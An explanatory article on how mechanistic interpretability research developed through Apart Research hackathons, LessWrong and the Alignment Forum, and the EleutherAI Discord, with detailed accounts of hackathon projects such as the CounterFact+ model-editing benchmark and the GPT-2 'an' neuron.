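# Hackathons, online forums and chat communities in the growth of interpretability research

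## What were these venues, and why did interpretability research gather in them?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer how a neural network computes its outputs. Engineers train a network instead of writing it line by line, so even its makers do not know what procedure it has learned. People also use the term more loosely for any study of a model's internals and for the community that does it. From about 2020, much of this research developed outside universities and journals. Researchers posted findings on web forums, planned projects on public chat servers and ran experiments at weekend competitions called hackathons. How well people can use these venues to check results, train newcomers and set the field's habits depends partly on what the research involves, which an outsider can follow after learning a few ideas.

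### Inside a language model

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes every position in the text in parallel. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions, and the weights stay fixed afterward. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are called activations, and they differ from text to text.

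Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at the AI company Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind, described how transformers work in a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Attention heads move information between positions. One set of a head's weights determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and another determines what to copy from them. Neurons, which each output a single number, then process that information. Because every layer adds to the same list, researchers can use a technique called the logit lens, which cuts off the last few layers and converts the unfinished list directly into a next-token prediction. This early prediction is often decent.

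A feature is something the model has computed about its input, such as "this token is a verb". Nanda expected features to correspond to directions in the space of activations, so one feature may be spread over many neurons. Models also seem to pack in more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. This causes some interference between features, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to interpret. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool from 2023 on, is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

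A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable task. The standard example is the induction head. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field by two academic researchers, explains it with the text "ABABA". Some attention heads locate an earlier "A", others attend to the token after it, and the model predicts "B".

### What an experiment looks like

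*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. A common way to validate a description is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see what changes in the output.

A competent model completes the sentence "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Anna gave a book to" with "Ben". Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head copies the right name to the end of the sentence. She runs the model and finds that its score for "Ben" is 3 points higher than its score for "Anna". She then runs it again on the same sentence, replacing that head's output with either zeros or the head's average output over many other sentences. If the gap shrinks to 1 point, the head seems to have supplied 2 of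 the 3 points.

A small drop in performance after an ablation can mean that the head does little, or that something else has taken over its role. Earlier work on sentences of this kind had found that when researchers ablate every head that does the copying, other heads start to do it, so the prediction suffers less than it otherwise would. Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil studied these "backup heads" over a hackathon weekend. Their project, one of the winners reported in Kran and Nanda (2022), *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, showed similar backup behaviour whichever way they interfered with the original heads. They also found "backup backup heads", which Nanda, one of the judges, had not expected.

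An experiment like this needs no training run, only a copy of the model's weights and some code that can overwrite an activation. On a small model, it gives results quickly. This is a large part of why a weekend could be long enough for a research project.

### The venues

Apart Research is a remote-first AI safety organisation that runs weekend research hackathons, first called Alignment Jams and later Apart Sprints. The hackathons announced in a 2023 invitation, *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, were open to people of all skill levels, in teams of one to five, at a local site or online. Each team submitted a PDF report, and established researchers reviewed some of the reports. By March 2026 Apart Research counted more than 6,000 participants across 55 events, a total that includes its events on all AI safety topics, not only interpretability.

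EleutherAI began as a server on Discord, a chat platform best known among video-game players. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a research group with no formal membership. Anyone could join the server, read nearly every channel, propose a project and recruit volunteers for it. EleutherAI is now a non-profit institute with 15 staff. The server is still public and its main workplace, but the institute now asks people who are only learning about AI research to observe more than they talk.

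The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability workspace ran on Slack. MATS, a mentored research programme in AI safety, listed the workspace under "Research Collaborators" in its *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub*, so one of its uses was finding people to work with. Smaller Discord servers had narrower purposes, such as hosting a reading group for mechanistic interpretability papers.

LessWrong is a public forum, founded in the rationalist community, where much AI safety research appears. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly.

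These venues overlapped a good deal. "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo is one of the highest-scoring entries on *Alignment Jam*, LessWrong's page for hackathon projects, and is also marked as an Alignment Forum post. Work that started at a hackathon could therefore reach the field's regular readers without going through a journal.

### A short timeline

Most of the dates up to 2024 come from the slides that Saphra and Wiegreffe made for their paper.

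- November 2018: Academic researchers who study the internals of language models hold the first BlackboxNLP workshop.
- March 2020: Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI begin the Circuits articles on Distill, an online journal, and use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public for the first time. The series is about image models and runs until April 2021.
- July 2020: Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao found EleutherAI. In the same month the main computational linguistics conference, ACL, has its first track for interpretability.
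- December 2021: Members of the Circuits group, now at Anthropic, start the Transformer Circuits reports and turn to language models. The report on induction heads follows in March 2022.
- November 2022: Esben Kran, Apart Research and Nanda host the first interpretability hackathon. The event record, Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, shows 25 entries.
- 2023: EleutherAI incorporates as a non-profit. The first papers whose authors call their work mechanistic interpretability appear at an academic conference, ICLR, and MIT hosts an invitation-only workshop.
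- 2024: The machine learning conference ICML holds its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability. In November Apart runs a hackathon with tools from the company Goodfire; one participant's write-up, *Apart Hackathon* (2024), describes an attempt to spot harmful prompts from sparse autoencoder features.
- September 2025: The review by Sharkey and colleagues appears in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its authors come from AI companies, non-profits and universities.
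- January to April 2026: Apart holds events on AI manipulation, technical governance, AI control and biosecurity. None of the six events from October 2025 onwards on Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* page has interpretability as its announced theme.

### Why outside academia?

Interpretability research gathered in these venues even though academia already had room for it. BlackboxNLP quickly became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and its regulars were already studying attention heads, single neurons and the geometry of activations. Yet Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. They give no count to support "most", and they write from the academic side of the field. Still, their account fits the dates, and they name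 several causes.

One reason is that the founders, Olah's group, started with image models. Olah coined "mechanistic" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, the dominant method at the time, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a classification. In 2020 machine learning researchers paid far more attention to vision than to language. An analysis by Saphra found that over three times as many papers at that year's ICML cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. When the group moved to language models in 2021, the area already had several years of literature, but the group did not engage with the people who had written it. It also kept publishing on the web. Later authors may well have copied this, since the reports they most admired were web pages, but this is an inference from the order of events.

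The origin of the newcomers is better documented. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, and many came because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk which deeper understanding could reduce. Phang and colleagues recall that EleutherAI's early members were likewise mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. For somebody who read LessWrong for its arguments about AI risk, posting there was the obvious way to reach the people whose opinion mattered, whereas they would have known nobody at a computational linguistics workshop. Many of the academics, in turn, did not know that the other community was growing. ACL's rules on preprints also put some people off until the association changed them.

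Some members of the alignment community opposed formal publication on principle because they thought understanding models better would speed up dangerous capabilities. On AXRP, Nanda said this was his best guess at how his own work could do net harm. He gave the example of a paper on a rival to the transformer, which compared its design with induction heads and may have been inspired by them. He worried most about work closely tied to improving frontier models, and less about work on circuits in small ones. This concern can explain why some findings stayed private or went to closed workshops. But it is a poor reason to choose an open forum over a journal, because engineers at a competing lab can read a LessWrong post as easily as a conference paper.

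Free models, tools and guides made it possible for people without a laboratory to take part. EleutherAI released language models that anyone could download, and OpenAI's small GPT-2 was also public. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library that reduces common operations on a model's internals to a few lines of code. In *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation*, part of his list of open problems for newcomers, he says the library greatly sped up his own research and notes that the labs rarely release their internal tools. He also wrote a guide meant to prepare beginners to attempt original research. These resources can't explain why the work stayed outside academic venues, because professors and their students could download the same models and library.

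Chat servers also had their own attractions. Phang and colleagues report that Discord's light tone made people more willing to share negative results and half-supported conjectures, which formal papers tend to leave out, and that an idea could become an experiment very quickly. They concede that outsiders could take ideas from the public channels and publish them without credit. Their account is the organisers' view of their own server, and it plausibly explains why people stayed but explains less about why they came.

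The evidence is weakest for the idea that people worked independently because universities had few posts or supervisors for this kind of research. MATS became a main point of entry for people from outside machine learning after 2021, and its hub listed funders who might support independent researchers. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gave millions in grants for the work. Nanda was working independently in early 2023. These facts are consistent with a shortage of university places, but they establish only that there was a paid route around the university. People may have taken it because no supervisor would have them, because a grant came faster than a doctorate, or because they thought advanced AI would arrive before they could finish one.

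## How did a weekend hackathon work, and what did it produce?

Apart Research held its first interpretability hackathon from Friday 11 to Sunday 13 November 2022. About 70 people submitted 25 projects. The organisation's previous hackathon, on the behaviour of language models rather than their internals, had produced 7 projects from 15 people. After much more work, one of the 25 projects became a peer-reviewed paper that exposed a gap in an existing benchmark.

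### From Friday evening to Sunday afternoon

Participants registered on itch.io, a website where independent developers publish video games and hold game-making contests. Each research report has a page on the site. Participants used Discord to ask questions and find teammates. Some worked at local sites in London, Paris, Aarhus, Tallinn or Atlanta, and those without a local site could meet in GatherTown, a virtual space. The organisers mainly wanted mid-career professionals who were considering AI safety, but they admitted anyone, including people who could not program.

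The weekend opened at 6 p.m. Central European Time on Friday with an introduction and a talk by Neel Nanda. He explained mechanistic interpretability for transformers and demonstrated EasyTransformer, the library he later renamed TransformerLens. Teams of up to six then had until 2 p.m. on Sunday to hand in a PDF report that discussed their findings in the context of AI safety. This left 42 and a half hours, including nights, though not everybody used all of that time. Participants in the previous hackathon had worked 17 hours on average, and one of them won a prize while also attending a retreat that weekend.

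Starter code made such a short deadline workable. Apart Research pins a repository called "interpretability-starter" on its GitHub page, and the organisers gave teams similar templates so they could start by modifying a working experiment. For the next interpretability event, in January 2023, Nanda advised participants to copy freely from his demos, use a free online notebook and pick a small model that somebody else had trained. He said a tiny network trained on an algorithmic problem offered the best chance of a complete explanation, because the researcher already knows what the right answer looks like. People who chose a small language model should not expect to finish anything, he said, though they might make some progress.

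The organisers counted 147 signups, so just under half of those who registered submitted something. The proportion was similar at the hackathons before and after it. The earlier one had 29 signups and 15 participants, and Apart Research reported 63 signups and 34 submitters for a December 2022 event on AI testing. Signup figures for these weekends are therefore about twice the number of people who did research.

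After the deadline, participants scored one another's projects. The event record kept by Apart Research shows 217 ratings. Each covered five criteria, which accounts for the 1,085 ratings that the organisers announced, and it works out at nearly nine raters per project. Alignment Jam (2023), the event page for the January edition, defines the criteria, each worth one to five stars:

- ML safety: how well the team argues that the result helps with alignment and with understanding neural networks.
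- Mechanistic interpretability: how informative the result is for that field, for instance through a new method.
- Novelty: whether the result is new and surprising.
- Generality: whether the team tested its hypothesis on more than one or two prompts.
- Reproducibility: whether others could easily rerun the work, and whether the rater expects the result to hold.

The judges made the final choice, using the ratings as a guide. In November the judges were Nanda and Esben Kran of Apart Research, who gave out $2,200 in prizes.

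The assessment was quick. The announced schedule left four hours between the deadline and the award ceremony, so a judge who read all 25 reports in that time would have had less than ten minutes for each. A rater could also score a project's reproducibility without running its code. The participants' vote in January was even less thorough, because projects had few ratings. One entry, jakub151's *The Start of Investigating a 1-Layer SoLU Model*, had only two raters, and itch.io, which marks down projects with few ratings, cut its 4.5 stars for novelty to 3.67. Under the site's formula, a cut of that size means the median project had three raters.

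Judges who read quickly can miss a basic flaw. At the December event, the judges gave an honourable mention to a benchmark that measured how well models resist bad training data by how much they get worse when trained on wrong answers. A forum reader pointed out that a model that always outputs 42 would get a perfect score, because it can't learn anything.

### What the judges rewarded

Alex Foote, one of the November winners, worked alone on a routine task in interpretability research. To guess what a neuron responds to, researchers look up the passages in a large dataset that activate it most. These passages can be long, and most of their words may be irrelevant to the neuron. Foote's program extracts the core sentence and removes words to find the shortest text that produces a similar activation. It then uses BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, to swap each remaining word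 for likely substitutes, and measures the activation again. Comparing the swaps that preserve the activation with those that destroy it shows which parts of the text matter.

One neuron in a small eight-layer model had an activation of 2.90 on the string `.](bjc201156f1){#fig1`, apparently markup that points to a figure in a scientific article. Removing the opening full stop and bracket reduced the activation to 0.04, and replacing the code in parentheses with "thumb" reduced it to 0.02. A reader who had only the full passages would have struggled to see that the activation depended on both parts.

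Nanda called it "a really awesome project" but explained that part of it could not work because the model was autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it. A neuron's activation on the fifth token therefore depends only on the first five tokens. Cutting the words after the neuron's peak makes a passage shorter to read, but Nanda described tests that cut or replace those words as "totally meaningless" because they cannot reveal anything about the peak.

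Foote's own example illustrates the problem. Several variants changed only the ending, replacing `{#fig1` with `{#;` or `{#}`, and all of them scored exactly 2.90. If the peak falls on the code in parentheses, as the other figures suggest, the ending could not have affected it, so the identical scores are not evidence that the neuron ignores the ending. The objection does not apply to the variants that changed earlier text, which are still informative and are the more useful part of the method.

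Nanda offered to discuss developing the program into a more robust tool. Apart Research lists a May 2023 publication, "Interpreting language model neurons at scale", which would be a natural next step, but the title alone doesn't establish that the paper grew out of Foote's hackathon project. Foote won again at the December hackathon, with tools for tracking a model's error on chosen groups of tokens during training.

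The winning project, by Sato, Mukobi and Govil, addressed a worry about using ablation to study backup heads. Ablating a head by setting its output to zero can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the backup behaviour might have been a reaction to that. The behaviour also appeared under other kinds of interference, so that explanation looks unlikely. In his feedback, Nanda mostly raised questions the team had not reached. He wanted to know why the backup heads react, whether a particular direction in the activations triggers them, and whether they start attending to different words.

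A team of six from Israel trained a network to play Connect Four. Mathematicians have solved this game, and the perfect strategy follows fairly simple rules. The team hypothesised that a network which plays well would represent the board in terms of those rules. They used TCAV, a technique that collects a network's activations on examples with and without some concept, finds the direction that separates the two groups, and measures how much the network's output depends on that direction. The team reported that they had found both simple and complex concepts and that this had helped them beat the network. Nanda told them that they did not seem to have made much progress, but credited them with an original idea worth pursuing. The project still won a prize, so winning one did not necessarily mean that a result was right or that the judge thought the team had found much.

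One of the other teams investigated why Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, starts repeating itself when a recording ends in silence. Others looked at how GPT-2 handles words such as "and" and "not", or at image patches that change how an Atari-playing agent behaves.

### Loud facts

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Julia H. Persson and Jochem Hölscher spent the weekend on model editing, a way to change something a trained model has memorised without having to retrain it. An obvious use is correcting outdated facts. A good edit must be specific, meaning it changes the intended fact and nothing else.

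They tested Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues had published earlier that year. ROME alters the weights of a single multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons. Earlier researchers had proposed that MLPs work somewhat like a lookup table, in which the activations for "Louvre" serve as a key and the MLP's output supplies associated information, such as "Paris". Within an MLP, a grid of weights *W* turns an incoming list of numbers *x* into an output *Wx*. A rank-one edit replaces *W* with *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are two fixed lists of numbers, and the output becomes:

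(*W* + *uv*ᵀ)*x* = *Wx* + (*v* · *x*)*u*

The edit always adds the same list *u*, scaled by how closely the input matches *v*. To make the model place the Louvre in Rome, ROME sets *v* to match the activations for "Louvre" and *u* to make "Rome" the likely continuation. On inputs unrelated to the Louvre, *v* · *x* should be close to zero and the edit should do almost nothing.

The edit works on the sentence it targets, but the team found that any mention of the Louvre could then bring up Rome, even when the text was about something else. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome". The team called such associations "loud facts". The formula suggests a possible reason, though this is an inference the team did not test. The edit adds *u* to the residual stream wherever "Louvre" appears, whatever the rest of the text is about, and attention heads at later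 positions can copy it from there.

The edits were also too narrow. After the team edited the model so that Michelle Obama was married to Trump, its answers did not reflect that Trump was married to her. After they moved the Louvre to Rome, its answers did not place the museum in Italy. The team also tried fine-tuning, training the model a little further on the new fact. This seemed to work better for the step from Rome to Italy, and loud facts appeared less often but still occurred.

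ROME's developers had tested for side effects, and their method had scored well. Nanda thought the project was a clever minimal example of a gap in their metrics, but added that those metrics were better than the ones in other papers. The hackathon team proposed a harder test, Specificity+, and guessed that it would detect the problem.

### From a weekend project to CounterFact+

The harder test became a benchmark called CounterFact+. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023), which introduced it, left out the questions about logic and concentrated on specificity. The paper was published in *Findings of ACL*, the peer-reviewed companion to the ACL conference's main proceedings, so the finding reached the academic language researchers whom much of the new interpretability community had been ignoring.

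They started from CounterFact, the benchmark that came with ROME. It contains 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The tester edits one of these statements into the model and then asks about similar subjects for which the original answer is still correct. For example, the model should still complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French". If it answers "English", the edit has also changed what the model says about a subject it wasn't meant to affect.

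These prompts never mention Darrieux, so they are poorly suited to catching a side effect that appears when a prompt does mention her. CounterFact+ puts the edited statement before each prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still "French". The paper calls the benchmark dynamic because the added sentence depends on the edit.

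The paper also changes how to measure the damage. CounterFact came with two measures, which compare only the correct answer and the answer that the edit introduced. The Neighborhood Score is the share of prompts on which the edited model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's answer. The Neighborhood Magnitude is the difference between those two probabilities. Neither can register a change to any other word, yet the Louvre edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". The new measure, Neighborhood KL Divergence, compares the predictions of the original model, *P*, with those of the edited model, *P*\*, over every word *w* in the vocabulary:

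NKL = Σ *P*(*w*) log( *P*(*w*) / *P*\*(*w*) )

It equals zero if the edit has changed nothing, and it grows as the two sets of predictions move apart.

Suppose a model can output only three words and has to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". Before the edit, it gives Paris a probability of 0.60, Rome 0.20 and Vatican 0.20. After the edit, it gives Paris 0.45, Rome 0.05 and Vatican 0.50. Paris still beats Rome by 0.40, so both older measures are unchanged. The KL divergence is about 0.27 because it also takes into account the probability of Vatican, which is now the model's most likely answer.

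Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues applied the benchmark to three editing methods on three models. The methods were ROME; MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several MLPs; and FT-L, which fine-tunes a single layer while limiting how much its weights can change. The Neighborhood Scores for the two larger models were as follows.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
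|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| FT-L | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |

On the old benchmark, an edited GPT-J scored almost as well as an unedited one. On the new benchmark, ROME's score fell by 46 percentage points and MEMIT's by 42. The edits don't account for the whole drop, because the unedited model also lost 20 points. The paper suggests that models tend to repeat what they have just read, so the word "English" in the added sentence makes any model more likely to answer "English". Subtracting those 20 points leaves a loss of 26 points for ROME and 22 for MEMIT, compared with 5 for FT-L.

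The new measure showed the same pattern. For GPT-J, the divergence grew about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT between the old benchmark and the new one, but only by a factor of 1.6 for FT-L. On the old benchmark, ROME and MEMIT had matched or beaten fine-tuning on specificity, but on the new one fine-tuning did better on all three models. Earlier tests had found fine-tuning weaker in other respects, such as making an edit hold when somebody rephrases the question, so this result doesn't make it the better method overall.

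The evidence is strong for what it covers, because thousands of edits went into each score and the gaps between methods are far larger than the margins of error. But the paper tested only one edit at a time, although MEMIT is designed to make thousands at once, and it did not test conversations. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and there were faint signs that edits become more specific in larger models. However, larger models also do better on the benchmark without any edit, and the results don't separate the two effects.

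Over the weekend, the team made the observation and produced first versions of the experiments. The finished paper added the full benchmark, the new measure and the runs on three models. Hölscher is listed in the acknowledgements, not as an author. Three researchers from outside the original team joined as authors, including Kran, who had been a judge.

### One neuron and the word "an"

The January 2023 edition attracted 15 entries, and the judges' favourite became the best-known project to come out of these events. In it, Joseph Miller, an engineer in alignment research, and Clement Neo, a third-year undergraduate, asked how GPT-2 knows when to use "an" instead of "a". The choice depends on the word that follows, which the model has not produced yet.

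They needed a sentence in which the model would predict "an" as the next word, which was so difficult with the smallest GPT-2 that they moved to a larger version. They settled on a text that describes picking a pear from a pear tree and then stops mid-sentence at "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a 64% probability of coming next. Using the logit lens, they saw that "an" became more likely than "a" after the MLP in layer 31.

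They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the sentence and saved the activations. They ran it again with "lemon" in place of "apple", which made the model predict "a", and replaced the activations of one piece of the model at a time with the saved ones. A piece matters if restoring it moves the prediction back toward "an". Restoring the whole MLP in layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference between the two runs, and restoring just one neuron in it, number 892, recovered 50%.

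The neuron's output weights point strongly in the direction that represents "an", so activating it makes the model more likely to predict that word. In a longer write-up for the forum, "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", Miller and Neo checked this on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. A neuron they found for "though" was less specific, because it also promoted "however". They acknowledged that they had not fully answered their original question, because they had not found how the model works out that a word like "apple" is coming.

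Neo had uploaded the hackathon version, *We Discovered An Neuron*, 93 seconds before the deadline. Nanda said in his feedback that he had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to single neurons and was surprised that it worked. He found the patching evidence convincing and the rest weaker. The pair had reversed the neuron's sign and called this an ablation. He explained that an ablation should instead set the value to zero or, better, to an average, because the neurons in this model almost never take strongly negative values. He also asked them to repeat the analysis on other models.

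Five other participants rated the entry, and their scores placed it first for reproducibility but eleventh of 15 for both generality and relevance to safety. The low rankings are fair for a study of one neuron in one model, but the judges still gave it first prize. They seem to have valued a thorough investigation above a broad claim.

### Problems that somebody else chose

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, thought the field had too many projects of this type. In his view, interpretability researchers tended to pick models and tasks on which their methods were likely to succeed. In February 2023 he published two small trained networks and challenged anyone to work out the rule he had used to label their training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both challenges at an Alignment Jam.

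One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper disclosed that the rule was simple and gave one image, of a "1", as a hint. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer and saw the images fall along the two arms of a V. The hint image was at the end of one arm, and after some guessing they placed its negative, with black and white reversed, at the end of the other. They concluded that 48 neurons detect the "1", 31 detect the negative, and the remaining 121 do nothing. The network assigns an image to class 1 if either group of detectors is active enough, and to class 0 otherwise.

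Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's first test of this account failed. They set the detectors to zero, and almost every image moved to class 1. The neurons that detect the negative are normally below zero when it is absent, so zero was not a neutral value for them. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used each neuron's lowest value instead, the results matched the prediction. Removing one group of detectors reduced performance to chance on the images that group was supposed to recognise and barely affected performance on the other group's images.

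They also applied causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another that, according to the explanation, is equivalent for that neuron. If the explanation is right, the network's answer should not change. They simultaneously made every swap their explanation allowed, and the network kept 93% to 94% of its answers. Casper confirmed the solution and, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, called it a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted the hint, however, which had allowed another person to find the rule just by playing with the network.

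In the other challenge, a transformer with one layer sorted pairs of numbers between 0 and 112 into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn froze its attention at average values and found that it still gave the same answer in 92.9% of cases, so attention had little effect on its answers. The classification depended almost entirely on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each input. These gave each pair two scores, and the network chose class 1 only when both scores passed a threshold. It had mostly memorised the shape of the two classes in compressed form. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore argued that nobody could realistically recover Casper's rule from the network, because the network had never learned it.

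Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk", since he had asked for the rule and they had not found it. They did not see this as a failure, because they had understood what the model does, which is the purpose of interpretability. Casper was more pessimistic. If networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning a compact procedure, then even an excellent account of a network may not contain the new knowledge about the world that some people hope researchers will one day extract from models. The two views are compatible, because the explanation was good even though what it explained was less interesting than a rule.

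Each solution took two people, who described themselves as somewhat experienced, about 24 working hours, and Heimersheim spent a couple more days on the tests and the write-up. The weekend format suited this work, but participants still needed experience. Other people who attempted the challenges told Casper they had got stuck.

### Later editions

Apart Research returned to interpretability several times, including for the seventh Alignment Jam. *AI safety Hackathon*, an invitation to one of that jam's local sites, lists the same five criteria and welcomes people who can only come for four hours. LessWrong's Alignment Jam posts include an announcement for a weekend in June 2024 on computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must remember of the past to predict the future.

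By the event of 22 to 24 November 2024, the tools had changed. In 2022 teams had used Nanda's library to study attention heads and neurons in small models. Now Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, gave them access to features that sparse autoencoders had already extracted from a much larger model, Llama 8B. The invitation from the Groningen site, AISIG's *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, listed three kinds of project: studying and altering features, building tools to find them, and designing ways to display them. Nanda took part as an expert, as did Tom McGrath, who had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Prizes went up to $2,000. At the Lausanne site, *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon@EPFL* advertised mentors and free access to models.

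Ready-made features let a team skip the work of finding them, which would not be feasible in a weekend. But the team then has to trust work it did not do and cannot easily check. The participants who used these features to separate harmful prompts from safe ones reported success, but stressed that they had done everything in two days and that the result needed further validation. There is no public list of winners or count of entries, so it is hard to judge how typical they were.

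In 2025 the themes became more specialised. From 30 May to 1 June, Apart Research's *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon* invited people to study routers, which select which of several AI models should answer a given request. Its partner, Martian, builds routers. Trajectory Labs recorded 15 attendees at the local site it hosted. In September, ARENA (2025), a training programme for technical AI safety work, held a two-day hackathon on misalignment, intended more for people already in training than for newcomers. Participants signed up through Apart Research. ARENA recorded 27 attendees, and each team could claim $400 of cloud computing.

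By then other groups had also taken up the format. *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026) invited people to work on a project over the weekend of 5 to 7 June 2026, find teammates in the hackathon channel of an interpretability chat server and submit their work on itch.io. The site's standard voting system would decide the results. The announced procedure was much the same as in 2022.

### How many entries became papers?

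Nobody has published a count of how many interpretability entries led to papers. At least one of the 25 entries from the November 2022 event led to a paper (CounterFact+), and a second did if the paper on neurons at scale came from Foote's project. Other teams may have published without mentioning the hackathon. On the January 2023 entry form, five of the 15 teams said they wanted to work toward publication, eight said maybe and two said no, but there is no record of how many published.

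Apart Research's overall totals don't show how often interpretability hackathon reports become papers. In November 2025 it counted 485 hackathon reports and 22 peer-reviewed papers, or about one paper for every 22 reports. It credited those papers to the 105 people in its fellowship, a programme of four to six months that follows the hackathons, but later credited the same number of papers to the hackathons themselves. The totals also cover every topic in AI safety, and they may leave out papers that participants wrote elsewhere.

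Counting only papers leaves out some of what the hackathons produced. Miller and Neo's work on a neuron and the solutions to Casper's challenges appeared as forum posts, with scores of 143, 119 and 71 on LessWrong's list of hackathon projects.

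## What did interpretability research on the EleutherAI Discord look like?

One of the early papers on using sparse autoencoders to extract features from a language model took three main researchers about four months in 2023. They organised part of the work in a thread on the EleutherAI Discord, a server that a few enthusiasts had set up in 2020 to build a free copy of GPT-3. By 2024, hackathon teams, who had only a weekend, could start from features that others had already extracted.

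### From copying GPT-3 to studying models

GPT-3 was much larger than earlier language models, and OpenAI did not let outsiders download it. In an anniversary post, EleutherAI (2021) recalls that the project began half as a joke on somebody else's Discord server, after a new paper made models of that size seem within reach. This was during the pandemic. Connor Leahy had generous access to Google's AI chips, but nobody expected to get very far. The group spent the rest of 2020 assembling the Pile, a large collection of training text. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, then offered the group free GPUs, and the group agreed to publish the weights of what it trained on them.

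EleutherAI's members regarded their first two finished models as practice and left them on hard drives for months. They released the models in March 2021 and were surprised by the demand. Larger models followed, including GPT-J, which the CounterFact+ team later used in its tests.

Interpretability research on the server grew out of members' concern about alignment. EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* describes how a single #alignment channel turned into many channels on different parts of the problem. Reading groups formed, including one on interpretability. All the founders eventually left to work on alignment full time, at OpenAI or at Conjecture, a research organisation that Leahy and Sid Black started. The new leaders thought interpretability was unusually easy for machine learning researchers to take up, and that EleutherAI could help most with larger models.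 Two of the projects they pointed to had channels called #interpreting-across-time and #interpreting-across-depth. In 2022, Phang and colleagues described the server's interpretability research as still unpublished.

EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 because, it said, most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working on research full time. The funders included Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave and Canva, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers had no others to study. Once other organisations began to release theirs, it could spend more time studying them.

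### How a project ran in public

A member with a research question usually ran the first experiments alone. If the results attracted interest, she recruited volunteers and asked for time on the shared GPUs, and the project might get its own channel. Members discussed nearly everything in writing, not on calls, so someone on another continent could search the messages, catch up and join partway through. Others read the channel to follow the project's news and sometimes helped fix a problem.

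Phang and colleagues compare this process to open-source software, where many people read the same code and somebody notices the bug. They argue that public research gets quality control in the same way. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on spectators actually checking the work, and Phang and colleagues give no examples or count of errors that spectators caught. They also report, as an anecdote, that a few people with little computer science background and no research experience became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

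This degree of openness was unusual even among volunteer groups. BigScience, a large collaboration that also trained an open language model, used a Slack closed to outsiders. LAION, which builds open datasets, had a public Discord but did a substantial part of its research on a private one.

The organisers acknowledge that the method had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest, delivered late or never delivered, which slowed projects down. Outsiders could take ideas from the channels, so the organisers sometimes cited their own tweets, or wrote up findings on their blog, to show who had been first. They considered possible harms before releasing a major model or dataset, but could not do this for every conversation and relied on members to be careful. They thought the benefits outweighed these drawbacks. The founding of the institute suggests that the trouble with volunteers was the most serious,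 since salaries directly address that problem but not the others.

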